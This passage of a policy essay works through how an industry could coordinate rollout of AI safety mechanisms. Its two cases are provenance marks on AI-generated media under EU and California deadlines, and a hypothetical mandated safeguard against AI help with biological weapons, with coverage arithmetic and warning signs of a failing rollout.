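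The channel also needs a deadline, or a firm could go years without acting on a warning. An institute could adopt the 90-day limit common for software flaws. It could then announce that a named safeguard had failed and whether the developer had replaced it, without revealing the method of attack. Developers who host their own models could easily meet that limit. Makers of open-weight models could fix only the next release, so they should hear about the weakness before they publish the weights.

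## A rollout plan for AI safety mechanisms, worked through

Before an industry can adopt a change together, a coordinator has to settle eight things: a specification, a test for when a company has finished, an inventory, dates, a gatekeeper, a way to check compliance, a plan for systems that cannot change, and a fallback. This section applies that procedure to two AI safety mechanisms to see how far it works. The first is machine-readable marking of AI-generated media, which companies are already rolling out under laws with deadlines and fines. The second is a hypothetical industry-wide rule requiring safeguards against AI help with biological weapons.

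### Two marks for the same picture

AI companies mark pictures in two ways. One is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A generator attaches a signed list of statements, called a manifest, that records which tool made the picture and any later edits. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the signature relies on the same kind of certificate that websites use. Software that opens the file can verify who signed it and whether the picture has changed since.

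This guarantee has limits. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard excludes some parts of the file from the check, so changes there go undetected, and that its designers never meant it to prove that a picture is authentic. A camera will sign a photograph of a fake image shown on a screen. The manifest is also separate from the picture itself, so a screenshot does not preserve it.

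The second kind of mark is an invisible watermark in the pixels, such as Google's SynthID. In September 2025 only Google, Meta and Amazon had deployed one, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). *Dream machine* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google had made 100 billion SynthID watermarks and was sharing the system with OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs. OpenAI uses both marks because a manifest holds more detail and a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Using both resembles a hybrid key exchange, since someone who wants to hide a picture's origin has to defeat two different mechanisms.

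### What the laws require, and when

The table combines three law firms' accounts: Faegre Drinker (2026) on the EU, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) on California.

| Who | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of generators | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 for large services; 30 September 2026 for all |
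| Large platforms | No direct duty to label | 1 January 2027: read the marks and show them |
| Sites that offer models for download | No duty under the marking rules | 1 January 2027: stop knowingly offering generators that leave out marks |
| Camera makers | No duty under the marking rules | 1 January 2028: offer marks, switched on by default |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, counted again each day |

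EU companies had little time to act on the guidance before the first deadline. The European Commission published its voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks ahead. The final guidelines on what the law means followed on 20 July.

California changed its rules after companies had complied with them. The first version took effect on 2 August and required large services to offer users a visible label. On 30 September a new law, SB 1000, immediately dropped that requirement and replaced the detection tool that companies had just built with a different one. A firm that had ignored the August deadline would have saved some work, which gives firms a reason to ignore the next one.

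SB 1000 did fix two weaknesses. It removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so small generators now have to mark their output. It also requires the hidden mark to work with widely recognised industry standards, which reduces the risk of incompatible products like those that held up IPsec.

### What happens to a mark after upload

In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested whether the marks reach the viewer (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools make only one or the other, so they got 17 files, 15 of which contained a machine-readable mark. They posted the files to four platforms and checked for a label a day later.

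The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Only files from Google's Gemini were labelled every time. TikTok missed OpenAI's files, although OpenAI attaches Content Credentials and TikTok says it reads them. TikTok had announced in July that it was joining C2PA's steering committee (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026).

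X labelled only files from its own Grok model and from the three tools that embed SynthID. X does not disclose its method, but this pattern suggests that it reads the SynthID watermark. By November it was testing automatic labels more widely, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026).

The researchers then downloaded what they could. Most of the marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own detectors can read, so the watermarks seem to have survived better than the manifests. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file. Without that label, someone who reposts the picture elsewhere is posting an unmarked file.

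The test used one account on one day, more than two months before the EU's deadline for existing systems, and later results may be better. These results are already better than those of an earlier 2026 test that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, in which Instagram labelled 14% of uploads.

Labeling was worse in the harder cases. The researchers also examined 400 posts on subjects such as war and floods, and found that only 14 of the 43 realistic fakes among them had a platform label. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because people who want to deceive are probably more likely to remove the marks.

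California's dates make this worse because the state required generators to add marks five months before platforms have to show them. When card payments moved off old versions of TLS, processors had to be ready before shops. Platforms could likewise have gone first with little effort. The platform rule, Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1*, also bars platforms from knowingly stripping standard marks where keeping them is technically feasible.

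### The marking plan

| Step | Marking AI-generated media |
|---|---|
| Specification | Content Credentials plus an invisible watermark. C2PA publishes the first as an open standard; Google controls SynthID |
| Test for "finished" | After upload to any large platform, a marked file shows a visible label and keeps a readable mark. A pass rate of 95% in repeated tests would be a reasonable start |
| Inventory | Generators, including those inside other products; editing tools; every upload and download route on each platform |
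| Date | August 2026 to January 2028, as above |
| Gatekeeper | Platforms for labels; model-hosting sites for generators |
| Check | Anyone can repeat the upload test. C2PA also certifies products that follow its standard |
| Legacy plan | None for existing pictures or for generators that people have already downloaded |
| Fallback | Platforms' own detection software, with a way for creators to contest its labels |

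A platform is a weaker gatekeeper than a browser because, although it can inspect every file as a browser inspects every certificate, it cannot refuse unmarked files when nearly all genuine photographs lack a mark. DNSSEC has the same problem with unsigned records. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that people will be deterred from removing Content Credentials only if viewers treat a missing mark as suspicious, which requires marking genuine pictures too. In October 2023, Leica began selling the first consumer camera that marks its pictures, and most major camera makers supported the standard by late 2025. But people will keep using older phones and cameras for years, and old photographs, unlike old certificates, do not expire.

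Model-hosting sites are gatekeepers for open-weight generators. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that California's rule covers any site that offers a generator's code or weights for download, free or paid. However, Morgan Lewis describes penalties for generators, platforms and camera makers but does not mention hosts, so it is unclear what a host would risk by ignoring the rule.

YouTube's detection system, introduced in May 2026, is a good model for the fallback. Creators can remove a label that the system applied by guesswork, but not one based on a more reliable signal. The EU's code could also use a quicker fallback. The European Commission promises to review the code at least every two years, which is slow if somebody publishes a tool that erases the main watermark.

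### The biological safeguard

Suppose governments agreed that every developer and host of a sufficiently capable model must stop it from giving serious help with biological weapons. Engineers know roughly how to build such a safeguard, since Anthropic already runs classifiers that do this for its own models. The coordinator's problem is to get every other developer and host to do the same.

The plan must first define "sufficiently capable". A limit based on computing power is easy to apply but measures capability poorly. A better rule would cover any model that, without safeguards, gives a person with basic scientific training much more help than public sources do, and any model whose developer cannot rule this out. Testers will disagree about borderline cases, and uncertainty about a threshold can weaken cooperation. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026)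 cites experiments on climate cooperation in which contributions collapsed when players did not know where the disaster threshold lay, even among those who wanted to cooperate. A crude threshold that every developer knows may therefore work better than an accurate one that they dispute.

| Step | Safeguard against help with biological weapons |
|---|---|
| Specification | Block detailed help with making or spreading a listed set of dangerous agents, with a cap on how many ordinary biology questions the safeguard may refuse. Leave the choice of filter to the company |
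| Test for "finished" | Every qualifying model that a company offers, old or new, withstands an agreed amount of expert effort, and no unfiltered route to it remains |
| Inventory | Developers list qualifying models; hosts and cloud companies list the copies they run, including fine-tuned ones |
| Date | At release for new models; within 90 days for older ones that a company hosts |
| Gatekeeper | Cloud companies and model hosts, but a refused developer can look for another |
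| Check | Government testers with confidential questions and no advance notice |
| Legacy plan | A filter in front of old models, or retirement. Short, public exceptions for named laboratories. Nothing for downloaded copies |
| Fallback | Limit the subject to customers the company has identified; screen orders at firms that make DNA |

The last row matters because no filter is perfect. According to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the state's new legislation will require gene synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, to verify their customers and check what they are sending. These checks apply whichever model advised the buyer, including an open-weight copy on a home computer. They also face a coordination problem, because a refused buyer can try a supplier in a place with no such law.

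Companies should agree on the fallback before they need it. Mengesha proposes a registry, kept by a public authority, in which AI labs, cloud companies and government agencies file what they would do in specified emergencies. The authority would look for gaps, such as two companies that each expect the other to act. A company could still file a plan and ignore it, so he suggests that participants post a bond that they forfeit if they fail to act.

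### Why 90% coverage can protect nobody

The two kinds of user respond differently to partial adoption, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten developers offer equally capable models. The five largest each have 18% of all use, or 90% together, and the other five each have 2%. An unprotected model gives someone planning a biological attack 100 units of help, and a safeguard cuts this to 5.

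The share of ordinary use covered is the sum of the adopters' shares. The help a determined misuser can get is the most that any single model offers, because they will look for that model.

| Case | Ordinary use covered | Help available to a determined misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts | 0% | 100 |
| The five largest adopt | 90% | 100 |
| Nine adopt, and one small developer refuses | 98% | 100 |
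| All ten adopt | 100% | 5 |
| The five largest adopt, and the other models give 40 units of help | 90% | 40 |
| All ten adopt, but one model is open-weight and as capable as the rest | Up to 100% | 100 |
| All ten adopt, but one model is open-weight and gives 40 units of help | Up to 100% | 40 |

Between the first case and the third, coverage of ordinary use rises from zero to 98%, but a determined misuser is no more constrained. All of the protection against that misuser comes when the last developer adopts.

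If the smaller developers' models are less capable, the five adopters reduce what he can get from 100 units to 40. This lasts only until the smaller developers catch up. If they are a year behind, governments have a year to get them to adopt the safeguard too. An open-weight model that gives 40 units doesn't improve by itself, but other people may train it further.

Some misusers are easily deterred. Suppose that 100 people a year ask for such help, that 80 of them give up when their usual chatbot refuses, and that the other 20 try other chatbots. If those 80 choose chatbots as everyone else does, five adopters stop 72 of them and none of the other 20. Stopping those 72 is worthwhile, though the 20 are probably more dangerous.

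Partial adoption works better for certificates. Chrome, Safari and Edge together have about 89% of web use, almost the same share as the five developers. When those browsers refuse SHA-1, about 89% of browsing is safe from forged SHA-1 certificates, even if every other browser accepts them, because an attacker cannot choose which browser a victim uses. A person who wants help with a weapon, however, can choose a model that lacks the safety mechanism.

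Marking media falls in between. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a platform shows 1,000 pictures, 200 of them made by AI, and labels 120 of those 200. An unlabelled picture now has a one in 11 chance of being AI-made (80 of 880), compared with one in five before, so even incomplete labelling helps viewers somewhat. But the 80 unlabelled AI pictures will include most of the deliberate fakes, and some of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that is unlabelled.

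These differences should change where a coordinator starts. Browser makers rightly concentrated on the dozen organisations that issued most SHA-1 certificates. For a biological safeguard, the coordinator should first contact the developer of the most capable unprotected model, even if it has few customers. Its lack of safeguards can also lead other developers to weaken theirs. Mengesha notes that under Anthropic's proposals, a developer may lower its required safeguards if a rival passes a capability threshold without them.

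### Signs that a rollout is failing

A rising headline figure can hide a lack of progress on the cases that matter. Platforms labelled 61% of the test uploads but only 33% of the realistic fakes on risky subjects. Similarly, SHA-1 nearly disappeared from popular websites while payment terminals still depended on it. The remedy is to publish a separate figure for the hard cases and base the target on it.

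Use of the old option may also stay high, as it did with long-lived SHA-1 certificates. For AI, the coordinator should track the share of requests that go to models without the safeguard. If that share levels off, the coordinator can restrict those models in stages, for example by first closing them to new customers, and then set a date to switch them off.

Exception requests are informative when many of them describe the same obstacle. If a dozen small hosts say they cannot afford a biological filter, a free filter will help them more than extra time.

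Even if every company follows the rule, their marks or filters may not work together, as happened with TikTok and OpenAI. A joint test before the deadline, with every generator's files uploaded to every platform, would find most of these failures in time to fix them.

A coordinator should worry more when no problems are reported than when a few are reported regularly. The certificate authority DigiNotar passed its audits before attackers used it to issue fraudulent certificates in 2011. Testers can test compliance checks by submitting known failures, such as a harmless generator that leaves out the required marks, and seeing whether the model host removes it. If nobody notices, the coordinator needs better checks before trusting any compliance figure.

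The most serious warning sign is misuse, or ordinary use, moving to companies outside the scheme. If an unprotected model runs on a large cloud service, governments can press the cloud company to require a filter. If people run it on their own computers, pressing companies already in the scheme further will achieve nothing, and the money is better spent on the fallback, such as screening DNA orders.

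Firms may also stop believing the date will hold, and ask for delays early or hurry to launch products that the old rules will cover. A coordinator can respond with a small requirement that takes effect soon, such as publishing which companies have passed the joint test. Mozilla did something similar when it published a list of websites that still used old versions of TLS.

### When the upgrade makes the product worse

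SHA-2 did the same job as SHA-1, and a bank's customers could not tell the difference unless their phones were too old to support it. An AI safeguard, however, can make a product less useful, and some of the people it affects will think it should not exist.

Marking shows both problems. In a survey cited in *AI Watermarking*, 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if its output had a watermark. Some studies find that people engage less with posts labelled as AI, which gives creators a reason to avoid the label. Anthropic added a text watermark because of the EU rules. Masnick (2026), who writes the blog Techdirt, objects that it treats people writing in a second language and some disabled users the same as people who set out to deceive. He also describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker sends footage to reporters anonymously, but her software has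 attached Content Credentials that could identify her, even though she never used AI.

A biological filter affects fewer people but can block a vaccine researcher's legitimate question. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect decisions about AI safety to involve ethicists, policymakers and the public, whereas the people who deal with security flaws are mostly specialists. Browser makers, for example, did not need to consult the public about whether to reject forged certificates.

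A shared date addresses the part of this objection that is about competition. The 30% were imagining a watermark on ChatGPT alone. If every large chatbot marked its text from the same day, most of those users would have no better chatbot to switch to. Firefox could similarly drop old versions of TLS once Chrome and Edge did the same. The drawbacks of safety mechanisms also tend to shrink. Anthropic's classifiers now refuse far fewer ordinary requests than the first version did, and a cap on such refusals in the specification would push other companies to reduce theirs.

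A shared date does not address objections to the mechanism itself, and those objections are sometimes right. A coordinator can respond by mandating less. Few people defend a right to detailed help with a biological weapon, so a rule limited to such help will meet less opposition than a general duty to make models safe. Similarly, a mark can name the tool without naming the person. SB 1000 generally bars checking tools from displaying personal information without consent, but software makers still have to keep names out of the file.

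Lawmakers already disagree about how far marking should go. The EU requires marks on AI-generated text, but California's law leaves text out. California has also exempted assistive technology, such as tools designed for disabled users, until 1 January 2029. An expiry date suits a contested safeguard better than a permanent rule does, because legislators will have to revisit the exemption with more than two years of evidence.
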